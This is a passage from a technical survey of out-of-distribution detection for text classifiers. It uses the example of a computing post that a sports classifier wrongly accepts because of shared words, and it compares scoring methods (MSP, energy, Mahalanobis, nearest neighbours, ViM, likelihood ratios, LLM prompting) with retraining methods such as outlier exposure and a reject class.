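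In a test on 20 Newsgroups, Bhattarai and colleagues treated computer graphics and gun politics as known and baseball as novel. They counted 23,133 words found only in the known groups, 6,921 found only in the baseball group and 5,786 found in both. About 46% of the distinct words in the baseball group also occurred in the known groups.

Very few of these shared words point clearly to one side. The paper classes 33 as novel, with an average score of 641, nine as known, with an average of 0.14, and 5,697 as common, with an average of 1.11. (These figures are approximate, because the groups add up to 5,739 rather than 5,786 and their averages don't match the paper's overall average.) The split suggests that most shared vocabulary is harmless and that a search for spurious cues can focus on a short list. But the known side also includes gun politics, so the counts cover more than the overlap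 between baseball and computing.

The same paper has a version for pairs of words, which compares how often two words occur in the same rule with how often each occurs separately. In principle this could distinguish "drive" with "disk" from "drive" with "field", but the published example for the newsgroups covers only five words, none of which has a separate computing sense.

The novelty score needs examples of the novel topic, so it can't detect an outlier that nobody has seen. It also describes the rules of a new classifier trained to separate the two groups, rather than those of the sports classifier that made the mistake. It is most useful for choosing words for the deletion test. When sports posts are compared with accepted computing posts, a low-scoring word that occurs in the computing posts is a good candidate.

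### Exploring outliers in groups

Reading accepted posts one by one is slow, and DeepLens, an interactive program by Song and colleagues, is meant to speed up this kind of work. It groups similar outliers, shows the ten most frequent words in each group and highlights prominent words in individual texts. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a developer has a classifier for information technology and basic science. She sees "players", "game" and "team" among the frequent words in one group of rejected texts and concludes that the data includes sports texts.

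Song and colleagues tested the program with 24 participants, each of whom used the full version on one task and a reduced version, without the groups and highlights, on another. Participants found an average of 3.54 types of outlier with the full version and 1.25 with the reduced one. They also reported fewer incorrect types with the full version (0.52 against 1.64). Song and colleagues did not test the groups and highlights separately, so the results don't show how much each contributed, although 23 of the 24 participants used the groups heavily.

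The program is limited in two ways as a tool for finding the cause of a false acceptance. First, its highlights come from a general BERT model that the researchers did not fine-tune, rather than from the classifier under examination, so they show what a text is about but do not explain the classifier's score. Second, by default it groups only rejected texts. It lists accepted texts in a separate table, mainly for comparison, and a disk-drive post that passed as baseball would be somewhere in that table. Grouping the accepted texts instead might bring such posts together, if the classifier represents them differently from real sports posts.

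### Testing patterns with edited texts

UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava used to test BERT and RoBERTa on sentence pairs, automates much of the procedure. A language model, GPT-4o, reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains "never" or "not". Researchers can then run this test on the whole dataset, and again after an edit to confirm that the pattern is gone.

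The system removed duplicates and faulty code from 625 proposals, leaving 172. It then looked for patterns significantly more common with one label than with the others, checked the link on held-out examples and kept the ten best.

Next, the system tests whether the classifier uses each pattern. It first looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one the pattern suggests. If the classifier still tends to predict the suggested label, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. A pattern passes if removing it lowers the probability of the suggested label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from a second dataset, and found that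 94 had kept the correct label.

The table shows five of the ten patterns. An odds ratio above 1 means the label is more common when the pattern is present. The drops appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Drop in probability (points) | Models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
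| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models, which is a good reason to test patterns as well as count them. However, the test could easily have missed a real effect, since there were only 27 pairs of original and edited texts for this pattern and the estimated drop was almost as large as for negation.

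On a collection of online comments, both models relied on all ten patterns that the system found. Removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by about 52 points in one training run. This fits the earlier example of a comment filter that reacts to the mention of a demographic group. The edits removed all the patterns in a comment together, so 52 points is an upper limit for any one of them. Removing insults such as "idiot", another of the ten patterns, had an even larger effect, but an insult may be what makes a comment toxic. Someone therefore still has to decide whether a model should use the words that the system finds.

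Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to rebalance the training data, without training on the edited texts. BERT's accuracy on the comment group with the worst results rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shared words, the best method raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%.

The paper uses datasets that it calls out-of-distribution, but their texts have labels that the classifier knows. The tests measure whether the classifier picks the right label, not whether it rejects outliers. The system's patterns must also be expressible as code. A test for the word "software" is easy to write, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the system does not detect bias related to topic or style.

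The method could still be adapted to computing posts. One would first compare how often the sports classifier accepts computing posts with and without "hit". A language model would then replace the word in the accepted posts, for example changing "a power surge hit my drive" to "a power surge damaged my drive", and the test would measure the change in MSP instead of a label's probability. The posts would still be about computing, so if their MSP fell below the threshold, that would be strong evidence that the word had caused the false acceptance.

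## Which scores reject such texts without retraining the classifier?

If "hit" and "run" let computing posts through, an operator can change the score that decides acceptance without retraining the classifier. In tests by Baran and colleagues on 20 Newsgroups, at a threshold that keeps 95% of sports posts, MSP accepted about 28% of computing posts, while the best of seven other scores accepted 6%. The other scores use information that MSP discards, such as the size of the logits or the position of a post in embedding space. Shared words can still distort them, though not always in the same way.

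### Temperature and energy

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The disk-drive post has logits of 4.9 for baseball and 1.0 for hockey, which give an MSP of 0.98. A temperature of 2 lowers the MSP to 0.88 and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.60, but the scores of genuine sports posts fall too. With two classes, the MSP is $\sigma(|z_1 - z_2|/T)$, which rises with the gap between the logits at any temperature. The posts therefore stay in the same order, and a baseball post that scored 0.97 still ranks below the disk-drive post.

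With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how texts rank by maximum softmax probability (MSP). Suppose one text's top logit leads the other two by 2 each, and another text's top logit leads them by 1.2 and 9. The first text has the higher MSP at a temperature of 1 (0.787 against 0.768) but the lower MSP at a temperature of 10 (0.379 against 0.436).

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern. It reports the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution texts. On four two-class tasks, temperature scaling did not change this share for maximum softmax probability (MSP). On four tasks with more classes, scaling lowered the share in three, for example from 85% to 80% on AG News, and raised it slightly in the fourth.

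The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

The detector accepts a text if $-E(x)$ exceeds a threshold. With $T = 1$, the disk-drive post has a negative energy of 4.92. A post with logits of 1.9 and −2.0 has the same MSP but a negative energy of only 1.92. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive the link between the two scores:

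$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

For the disk-drive post, the energy plus the largest logit is −4.92 + 4.9 = −0.02, the logarithm of its MSP of 0.98. A word that shifts both logits by the same amount leaves this sum and the MSP unchanged, but it does change the energy score. If "motherboard" lowered both logits by 3, adding it to the post would cut the negative energy from 4.92 to 1.92.

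Ordinary training gives the classifier little reason to learn such effects, however. Adding the same amount to both logits changes neither the softmax nor the training loss. In a bag-of-words classifier whose weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent raises a word's weight for one class by exactly as much as it lowers the weight for the other. The two logits then always add up to zero, and for a gap of $g$ between them

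$$-E(x) = \log\big(e^{g/2} + e^{-g/2}\big)$$

The energy score depends only on the size of the gap, so it ranks posts exactly as MSP does. Naive Bayes is an exception because its logits are log probabilities of the text together with the class. Its negative energy is therefore the log probability of the text, which an unfamiliar word lowers. A neural network's energy score can also rank posts differently from MSP, but on the four two-class tasks of Chen and colleagues, the two scores' acceptance rates were within half a percentage point of each other.

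The energy score does better with more classes. In Baran and colleagues' tests with four sports groups, it accepted 18% of computing posts instead of 28%. In the original image experiments, which had ten classes, average acceptance over six sets of outliers fell from 51% to 33%. However, the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the sets. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports a similar benefit on chatbot requests. Softmax scores were high for both supported and unsupported requests, and energy scores separated them better.

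None of this removes the effect of a misleading word. The energy depends mostly on the largest logit, so if "hit" raises the baseball logit, a second "hit" makes the post look even more like sport.

### Distances in embedding space

A classifier such as RoBERTa turns each post into an embedding $v$ before it computes the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far this embedding lies from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

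$$\text{MD}(x) = \min_c\, (v - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (v - \mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training posts spread around their class averages. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where sports posts hardly vary.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, both normally distributed within each sport. The first averages 1 for baseball and −1 for hockey, with a variance of 1. The second averages 0 for both sports, with a variance of 0.25. A post whose first number is 1.95 then has log-odds of 3.9 for baseball and an MSP of 0.98, whatever its second number is. A match report at (1.95, 0.5) has a distance of 1.9, while the disk-drive post at (1.95, 3) has a distance of 36.9, so any sensible distance threshold rejects the disk-drive post.

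This works only if the embedding contains something like the second number. Without it, both posts have a distance of 0.9. A classifier trained only on sports may not learn it, just as the image classifier described earlier had not learned to separate dogs from cats.

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) compared methods on three datasets of chatbot requests and found that Mahalanobis distance beat the others by a wide margin when the language model had been fine-tuned on supported requests. Fine-tuning had grouped these requests tightly, leaving the unsupported ones outside. But estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. The smaller version of RoBERTa has embeddings of 768 numbers, so the matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, while the sports training set of Baran and colleagues has only 2,363 posts. *Few-Shot Out of Domain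 Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) finds that the usual estimate performs poorly with few examples and proposes a corrected one.

Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of a class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every embedding to length one and uses the distance to the $k$th closest training example:

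$$s(x) = -\,\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The disk-drive post fails this test if few sports posts lie near it. Suppose the distance threshold is 0.6 and the post's cosine similarity to most sports posts is at most 0.5, which corresponds to a distance of at least 1, so the detector rejects it. If the baseball group includes 12 posts about statistics software whose similarity to the disk-drive post is 0.9, a distance of 0.45, the detector accepts the disk-drive post with $k = 10$ but still rejects it with $k = 50$. However, a large $k$ also penalises genuine sports posts on minor subjects.

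Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines both kinds of information. It measures the part $r(x)$ of the embedding that lies outside the directions in which the training posts mainly vary, and turns its length into an extra logit, $z_0 = \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that puts it on the scale of the others. The outlier score is the softmax probability of this extra class:

$$p_0(x) = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

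If the disk-drive post has an extra logit of 6, its outlier score is 0.75. A match report with the same baseball and hockey logits but an extra logit of 1 scores 0.02. ViM, like the Mahalanobis distance, fails if the embedding places computing posts among sports posts.

The 2023 comparison by Baran and colleagues included ViM and nearest neighbours but not the Mahalanobis distance. They applied every score to the same classifiers, which were based on RoBERTa, a model from 2019. The table gives results for the sports classifiers, with acceptance rates at the threshold that keeps 95% of sports posts. (This again assumes that the paper's FPR@95 treats sports posts as the positive class.)

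| Score | AUROC on computing | Computing posts accepted | Political posts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.957 | 27.9% | 30.5% |
| Energy | 0.970 | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 11.8% | 17.7% |
| ViM | 0.985 | 6.0% | 9.1% |

Replacing MSP with ViM would cut the computing posts accepted in the test set from about 407 to 88. Either score would wrongly reject about 59 of the 1,182 sports posts. Baran and colleagues don't report which computing posts were still accepted, so the 88 could include most of the ones with misleading words. DICE, a score that ignores some of the classifier's weights, did not help and accepted 96% of computing posts.

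Storing the 2,363 embeddings takes about 7 megabytes, and comparing a new post with all of them takes far less computation than running RoBERTa on it.

In the same study, ViM did badly when the training texts were short and the outliers long. With a classifier trained on headlines of about ten words, it accepted 87% of film reviews, compared with 20% for MSP and 0.2% for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours was also the best score on the shuffled headlines from known categories, but its AUROC there was only 0.676 and it accepted 86% of them. Distance scores can therefore also accept texts made entirely of familiar words.

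### General or fine-tuned embeddings?

An operator can measure distances in the fine-tuned classifier's embeddings or in those of the original pretrained model. Chen and colleagues compared the two using the same version of RoBERTa. In four tests the outliers came from classes held out of training (semantic shift), and in the other four from a different source with the same kinds of label, such as long film reviews for a classifier trained on short ones. The table gives the average share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution texts.

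| Score | Held-out classes | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57% | 89% |
| Energy | 54% | 89% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned embeddings | 34% | 81% |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained embeddings | 71% | 30% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned embeddings | 33% | 81% |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained embeddings | 64% | 29% |
| GNOME (both Mahalanobis distances) | 36% | 37% |

Fine-tuning made it easier to detect texts from new classes but harder to detect texts from new sources. To find out why, the researchers saved the model at several stages of fine-tuning and tested what information its embeddings still contained. As accuracy on the main task rose, it became harder to recover a sentence's length from its embedding or to tell whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and the model got worse at detecting long reviews as outliers. Training methods meant to preserve the original features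 reduced this damage, which supports the explanation that fine-tuning removes features needed to detect new sources.

GNOME, the researchers' own score, puts the two Mahalanobis distances on a common scale and averages them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{MD}_{\text{pre}}(x) - m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{\text{MD}_{\text{ft}}(x) - m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on in-distribution texts set aside for validation. The second model roughly doubles the computation. GNOME was slightly worse than the best score for either kind of shift but much better than a score chosen for the wrong kind.

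The disk-drive post comes from Usenet, like the training posts, but differs in topic, so these results suggest that fine-tuned embeddings should work better on it than pretrained ones. With a classifier trained on 20 Newsgroups, pretrained embeddings let through only 0.01% of outliers, compared with 50% for MSP. But those outliers came from other datasets and probably differed in style as well as topic, so the 0.01% figure may not apply to the disk-drive post.

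In experiments on images, by contrast, Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally made it harder to detect spurious outliers, such as water scenes given to a classifier of waterbirds. The effect was especially strong for scores based on embeddings. A computing post with baseball words has both a new topic and misleading features, so it is unclear which result applies. Averaging, as GNOME does, would at least avoid relying on one kind of embedding.

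### Separate prototypes for unusual members of a class

The same image study introduced Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement (SPROD), a distance score designed for misleading features. It represents each class by one or more average embeddings, or prototypes. If most pictures of waterbirds show water, a single average drifts towards water, and an empty lake then looks closer to the class than it should. SPROD corrects this in three stages:

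1. Average the embeddings of each class, after scaling each one to length one.
2. Assign every training example to the nearest average. Within each class, make one prototype from the examples assigned correctly and another for each wrong class that attracted some of them.
3. Move each example to the nearest prototype of its own class, then compute the averages again.

The outlier score is the distance to the nearest prototype. The method needs class labels but no labels for the misleading feature, and it leaves the network unchanged.

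On five image benchmarks, SPROD's average AUROC was 0.850, against 0.803 for nearest neighbours and 0.619 for MSP. At the threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution images, SPROD accepted an average of 49% of outliers, nearest neighbours 58% and MSP 88%. SPROD accepted 4.7% of the outliers on waterbirds, almost the same as nearest neighbours (4.8%), but 94% on CelebA, where the outliers are bald men.

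Zohrabi and colleagues also converted SPROD's distances into softmax probabilities, keeping the same embeddings and prototypes. Detection became much worse, particularly with two classes. So part of MSP's weakness comes from the softmax itself, which is consistent with the theorem on spurious features.

These benchmarks do not show whether the idea works on text, but it would be simple to apply because it needs only embeddings and labels. For baseball and hockey, it would give a separate prototype to baseball posts that resemble hockey posts, such as those about stadium parking. This might stop the main baseball average from depending so heavily on words like "hit". It could also make computing posts harder to reject if the second stage grouped the posts about statistics software together, because that group's prototype would lie close to computing posts.

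### Language-model likelihood

Another score is a text's perplexity under a language model trained on the sports posts, as described for one-class detectors. This leaves the classifier unchanged but requires training a second model. Unlike MSP, perplexity responds to words like "motherboard" if they are rare in the sports posts. But it also responds to every other word, including greetings and stock phrases unrelated to the topic.

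In 2021, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared this approach with MSP on 14 pairs of datasets. Arora and colleagues computed MSP with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and perplexity with a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model of similar size. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Training texts | Outliers | Kind of shift | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | Other news categories | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
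| Four Wikipedia categories | Other Wikipedia categories | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | Background | 0.662 | 0.979 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.671 | 0.779 |

MSP did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. This fits the researchers' argument that MSP is better suited to new topics than to new styles. Since computing is a new topic, these results are a reason to prefer MSP to perplexity for the disk-drive post.

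To estimate the best possible result, the researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier on examples of the outliers themselves. It scored 0.720 on the news pair, lower than MSP, but 0.996 on Wikipedia. Single words are evidently weak evidence of whether a news item belongs to the five known categories. In a simulation with artificial features, both approaches did no better than guessing once the outliers shared all their semantic features with the training data.

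Misleading features and repetition caused the worst failures. On HANS, whose sentence pairs are designed to expose reliance on shared words, MSP scored only 0.55. Perplexity scored 0.98, probably because the sentences follow unusual templates. But when the phrase "and true is true" was added five times to other sentence pairs, perplexity scored 0.20, far worse than guessing, because repeated text is easy for a language model to predict.

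A Usenet reply that quotes and repeats the sentence about the power surge would therefore get a lower perplexity and a higher MSP, both of which make acceptance more likely.

### Dividing out common words

The likelihood ratio is meant to cancel the effect of words that say nothing about the topic. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare a model $p_\theta$ of the training data with a background model $p_{\theta_0}$:

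$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log\frac{p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}{p_{\theta_0}(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}$$

The likelihood-ratio score divides the probability a text gets from a model trained on the original data by the probability it gets from a background model. A low value marks an outlier. The background model is trained on the same data after a random share of the symbols, usually 10% to 20%, is replaced, which destroys specific patterns but keeps general statistics. If the two models give the background part of a text the same probability, that part cancels out, and only the part specific to the training data affects the score.

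A word adds nothing to the score if it is equally likely under both models. Whether this is true of a shared word depends on the background model. In the simplest case, both models use only word frequencies. If $f(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in the sports posts, $\mu$ is the share of replaced words and $V$ is the vocabulary size, then the frequency of $w$ in the altered posts is about $(1-\mu)f(w) + \mu/V$. The table compares this background with a model of general English, using $\mu = 0.15$ and $V = 30{,}000$. The frequencies are invented.

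| Word | Frequency in sports posts | Frequency in general English | Log ratio, altered sports posts | Log ratio, general English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 0 |
| hit | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.16 | 2.08 |
| software | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0 |
| motherboard | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | −3.93 | −4.61 |

The ratio against general English counts typical sports words like "hit" strongly in favour of sport because sports posts use them more often, whereas the ratio against the altered posts counts "hit" no more than "now". A computing post with 15 words like "now", four like "hit" and one like "motherboard" scores 3.7 against general English, higher than the 2.1 of a genuine sports post with 19 words like "now" and a single "hit". Against the altered posts, the computing post scores −0.9 and the sports post 3.2, so a threshold can separate them.

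If "software" is common in the sports posts, neither background makes it count against a post. The ratio can therefore correct for words that are frequent everywhere and, with the right background, for words typical of sport, but not for computing words that are common in the sports posts.

Real language models also use context, which may help. After "a power surge", a model of general English may give "hit" a higher probability than a sports model does. The word would then be evidence that the post is off-topic.

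Ren and colleagues tested the ratio on images and bacterial DNA, and mention text only as an example. On DNA, the AUROC rose from 0.626 with plain likelihood to 0.755 with the ratio, which was less affected by how often the letters G and C occurred. MSP reached 0.634 and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.525, possibly because the new bacteria were close relatives of the known ones. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that both models must capture the background equally well and that the method has two settings to tune. Ren and colleagues tuned them on a separate set of outliers, or on simulated ones.

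Two papers give some evidence that the ratio works on text. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) used about 4,000 sentences that annotators had written to fall outside a chatbot's scope. Likelihood alone did not separate these well from supported requests, so the ratio was needed. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a fine-tuned large language model as $p_\theta$ and its original version as the background. It reports that the ratio detects outliers effectively, including off-topic questions to a question-answering system. This needs no further training if both versions are available, but each text has to go through both. This background is closer to general English than to altered sports posts, so the warning about "hit" applies.

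### Large language models as detectors

A large language model can also supply the embeddings for a distance score. In their 2023 comparison, Liu, Zhan and colleagues found that a simple cosine distance between embeddings did better than the other scores they tried. Newer embeddings don't always work, though, as *Text-ADBench* showed on the for-sale newsgroup.

The alternative is to describe the known topics in a prompt and ask a language model whether a text belongs to any of them. Recent results vary widely with the model and the prompt. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) gave four models the text of 2,909 scanned documents that fitted none of 16 categories, with the option to reject them. Across three prompts, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37% and 64% of the documents, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3% and 20%. The study did not measure how often the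 models rejected documents that did belong, so even the 64% could partly reflect a general tendency to reject. All four models are open-weight and three are fairly small, so stronger models may do better.

*Reject or Not?* (2025) tested whether models can recognise queries that a voice assistant should ignore. On the harder queries, the best models did about 10 percentage points worse with a generic prompt than with an optimised one. The paper concludes that prompting alone is not enough for practical use and that models need fine-tuning or access to relevant examples.

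The closest evidence on misleading content comes from question answering. *MisleadQA* (2026) asked models whether a passage applied to the case in a question. The models recognised 96% to 100% of the passages that applied but only 62% of those that did not, even though the latter stated their scope explicitly. They therefore made few false rejections but many false acceptances. A post about a disk drive may be easier to reject, since its topic is usually clear from the whole text, but the result shows that a model can overlook a mismatch that the text states.

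*Agentic Clustering* reports more encouraging results on virtual-assistant requests, described earlier, and they cover both kinds of error. But neither those requests nor the texts in the scanned-document study were chosen for containing misleading words.

Prompting also requires the most computation. Qwen 3 32B has about 290 times as many parameters as the smaller RoBERTa, and the computation per word grows roughly in proportion. A yes-or-no answer gives the operator no threshold to adjust. The operator could reduce computation by scoring every post with nearest neighbours or ViM and sending only those near the threshold to a language model. However, the language model would then never check a computing post that passes the first score by a wide margin.

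## Which changes to training make the classifier rely less on such words?

Retraining, unlike changing the score, can lower the weight the classifier gives to "hit" or make the classifier take account of the words around it. But "hit" is good evidence in genuine baseball posts, so if training weakens the word everywhere, some of those posts will fail the threshold too. To weaken it only in off-topic texts, the classifier needs examples of such texts or substitutes for them.

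### Deleting the word

The crudest fix is to delete a list of misleading words from every text before training and use. Without "hit", the invented post about the power surge falls below the threshold. But the score of a baseball post whose only weighted words are "hit" and "pitcher" (+2.0) also drops, from 0.968 to 0.881, and the classifier rejects it too. Each new misleading word must also be added to the list, and a contextual model may be able to predict a missing "hit" from the rest of the sentence.

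Real classifiers show a similar loss of accuracy. In the experiment on atheism and Christianity described earlier, removing misleading words improved accuracy on web pages but lowered it by about five percentage points on held-out posts. Some of that drop was probably the loss of an unfair advantage, since the original classifier recognised headers and frequent writers. Unlike those clues, sports words do carry information about the subject.

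Moon and colleagues raise this objection to removing keywords. They tested a related remedy, the residual ensemble, which trains one model to correct the errors of another that relies on keywords. It lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on three sentiment datasets. Simply hiding keywords in the training texts and keeping the original labels also did worse than their own method, described below.

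### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure keeps the word but shows the classifier texts in which it isn't evidence for any class. Hendrycks and colleagues take a trained classifier and continue its training on labelled posts together with unlabelled auxiliary outliers. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x')\Big]$$

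The first part is the ordinary loss on labelled posts. The second is smallest when the classifier gives all $K$ classes the same probability on an auxiliary text $x'$. The weight of this second part is $\lambda$, which Hendrycks and colleagues set to 1 for text.

In the bag-of-words classifier for baseball and hockey, the second part changes a word's weight in proportion to $n_w(x')\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $p$ is the probability of baseball. If the power-surge post were an auxiliary text, it would lower the weights of "hit", "run" and "drive". It would also lower the weights of "power" and "surge" by the same amount per occurrence, because $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is the same for every word in a text.

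The sports posts pull the weight of "hit" back up. The balance is easy to calculate if no text has more than one weighted word, the two sports are equally common and the two sets of texts are the same size. When $n_B$ baseball posts, $n_H$ hockey posts and $m$ auxiliary texts contain "hit", the best weight is

$$\theta_{\text{hit}} = \log\frac{n_B + \lambda m/2}{n_H + \lambda m/2}$$

Each auxiliary text thus counts as half a baseball post and half a hockey post. If 80 baseball posts and 20 hockey posts contain "hit", the word's weight is 1.39 without outlier exposure. Adding 100 auxiliary texts that contain "hit" lowers it to 0.62. If the other weights stay the same, the probability for the power-surge post is then 0.893, just below the threshold of 0.9.

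In a bag-of-words classifier, outlier exposure works like partly deleting "hit", because each "hit" loses as much weight in genuine baseball posts as in off-topic texts. A contextual model can do better because it can learn to ignore "hit" near "power surge" but still count it near "left field".

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network trained on 20 Newsgroups. The auxiliary texts were sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. FPR@90 is again the share of genuine posts that the system rejects when it catches 90% of outliers.

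| Outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR@90 before | FPR@90 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten collections | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42% | 5% |
| Newsgroup posts from another collection | 0.831 | 0.987 | 42% | 2% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.787 | 0.978 | 46% | 4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.799 | 0.935 | 45% | 19% |

These improvements are large, but the classifier was trained to recognise all 20 groups, including the computing ones, and every outlier came from another collection. The classifier may have learned to recognise unfamiliar sources and formats as well as unfamiliar subjects. The second row suggests this, because some of those newsgroup posts could well have been about subjects covered by the 20 groups. The test therefore does not show whether outlier exposure would stop a sports classifier from accepting a computing post from Usenet.

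### What the auxiliary texts need to contain

If no auxiliary text contains "hit", $m$ is zero and the weight stays at 1.39. In practice, the weight also stays there if the classifier can recognise the auxiliary texts more easily from other features. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it may pick up superficial cues unless the auxiliary texts resemble the training texts, and they found that preprocessing the auxiliary texts to make them more similar improved detection significantly. If the classifier learned to give uncertain predictions only for encyclopedic prose, the way it treats "hit" in a Usenet post might not change.

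In their image experiments, outlier exposure sometimes helped little with outliers close to the known classes. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average AUROC from 0.665 to 0.906, but when the outliers were photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the AUROC rose only from 0.615 to 0.631. In another experiment where the outliers also resembled the known classes, the AUROC rose more, from 0.879 to 0.933.

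Variety in the auxiliary data also helps. In one image test, the AUPR rose from 78.5% to 85.1% when the auxiliary set grew from 10 to 30 classes, but more classes barely raised it further. For text, a varied collection is more likely to contain each shared word in a sense unrelated to sport.

A broad collection of auxiliary texts has a different problem, which Rawat and colleagues describe as data leakage. If the collection includes computing articles, computing is no longer an unfamiliar subject, and a test on computing posts overstates how well the classifier will reject subjects it hasn't seen. An operator who expects computing posts should still include some, since doing so makes only the test misleading. If the collection includes sports articles, training makes the classifier less sure about the texts it should accept.

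### A reject class

One can also give the auxiliary texts their own class, $K+1$, instead of training the classifier to assign them equal probabilities for all topics. The loss for these texts is then $-\log p(K+1 \mid x')$, and the system rejects a text if the probability of class $K+1$ exceeds a threshold.

A reject class lets a bag-of-words classifier count "surge" against both sports at once, which it can't do when baseball and hockey are the only classes, and the weight on "hit" doesn't have to change. Suppose the power-surge post has a logit of 2.9 for baseball and 0 for hockey, and "power" and "surge" add 1.2 and 1.8 to the reject logit. The reject class then gets a probability of 0.51 and baseball only 0.46. A baseball post without those two words loses very little probability.

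But shared words can now make the system reject genuine sports posts. If a baseball post with the same baseball logit mentions a "power hitter" three times, and "power" has no weight for either sport, the reject class gets a probability of 0.66, and the system would reject the post at a threshold of 0.5. The accuracy of the sports labels wouldn't reveal this error, so an operator has to measure false rejections separately.

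Researchers disagree about whether a reject class works as well as outlier exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues tried one and found it less competitive. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. On a ten-class image task, their classifier rejected 0.2% of genuine images when catching 95% of outlying scenes, compared with 17% in the published results for outlier exposure. On a 100-class task, it again rejected clearly fewer genuine images when the outliers were scenes (23% against 50%), but when they were house numbers the difference was within the variation between runs (40% against 43%).

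Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge the theoretical objection that a single extra class may capture only outliers that resemble its training examples. For example, a post about an unfamiliar piece of hardware may contain none of the words that raise the reject logit. Their experiments suggest that this is less of a problem than one might expect. But their text experiments used WikiText-2 as auxiliary data and took the outliers from other collections, so they share the main limitation of the newsgroup results above.

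### Generating outliers near the sports posts

PnPOOD, the method of Rawat and colleagues, tries to produce auxiliary texts that are close to the training posts without being about the same subject. It has four steps:

1. Take the first two tokens of a random training post as a seed.
2. Have GPT-2 continue the seed, steered by a list of words from another subject. The steering technique, called PPLM, adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, so that words on the list become more likely. It needs no fine-tuning.
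3. Compute a BERT embedding for each generated text and keep the text only if it lies just outside the cluster of training posts.
4. Train the classifier with the outlier-exposure loss, using the surviving texts as the auxiliary set.

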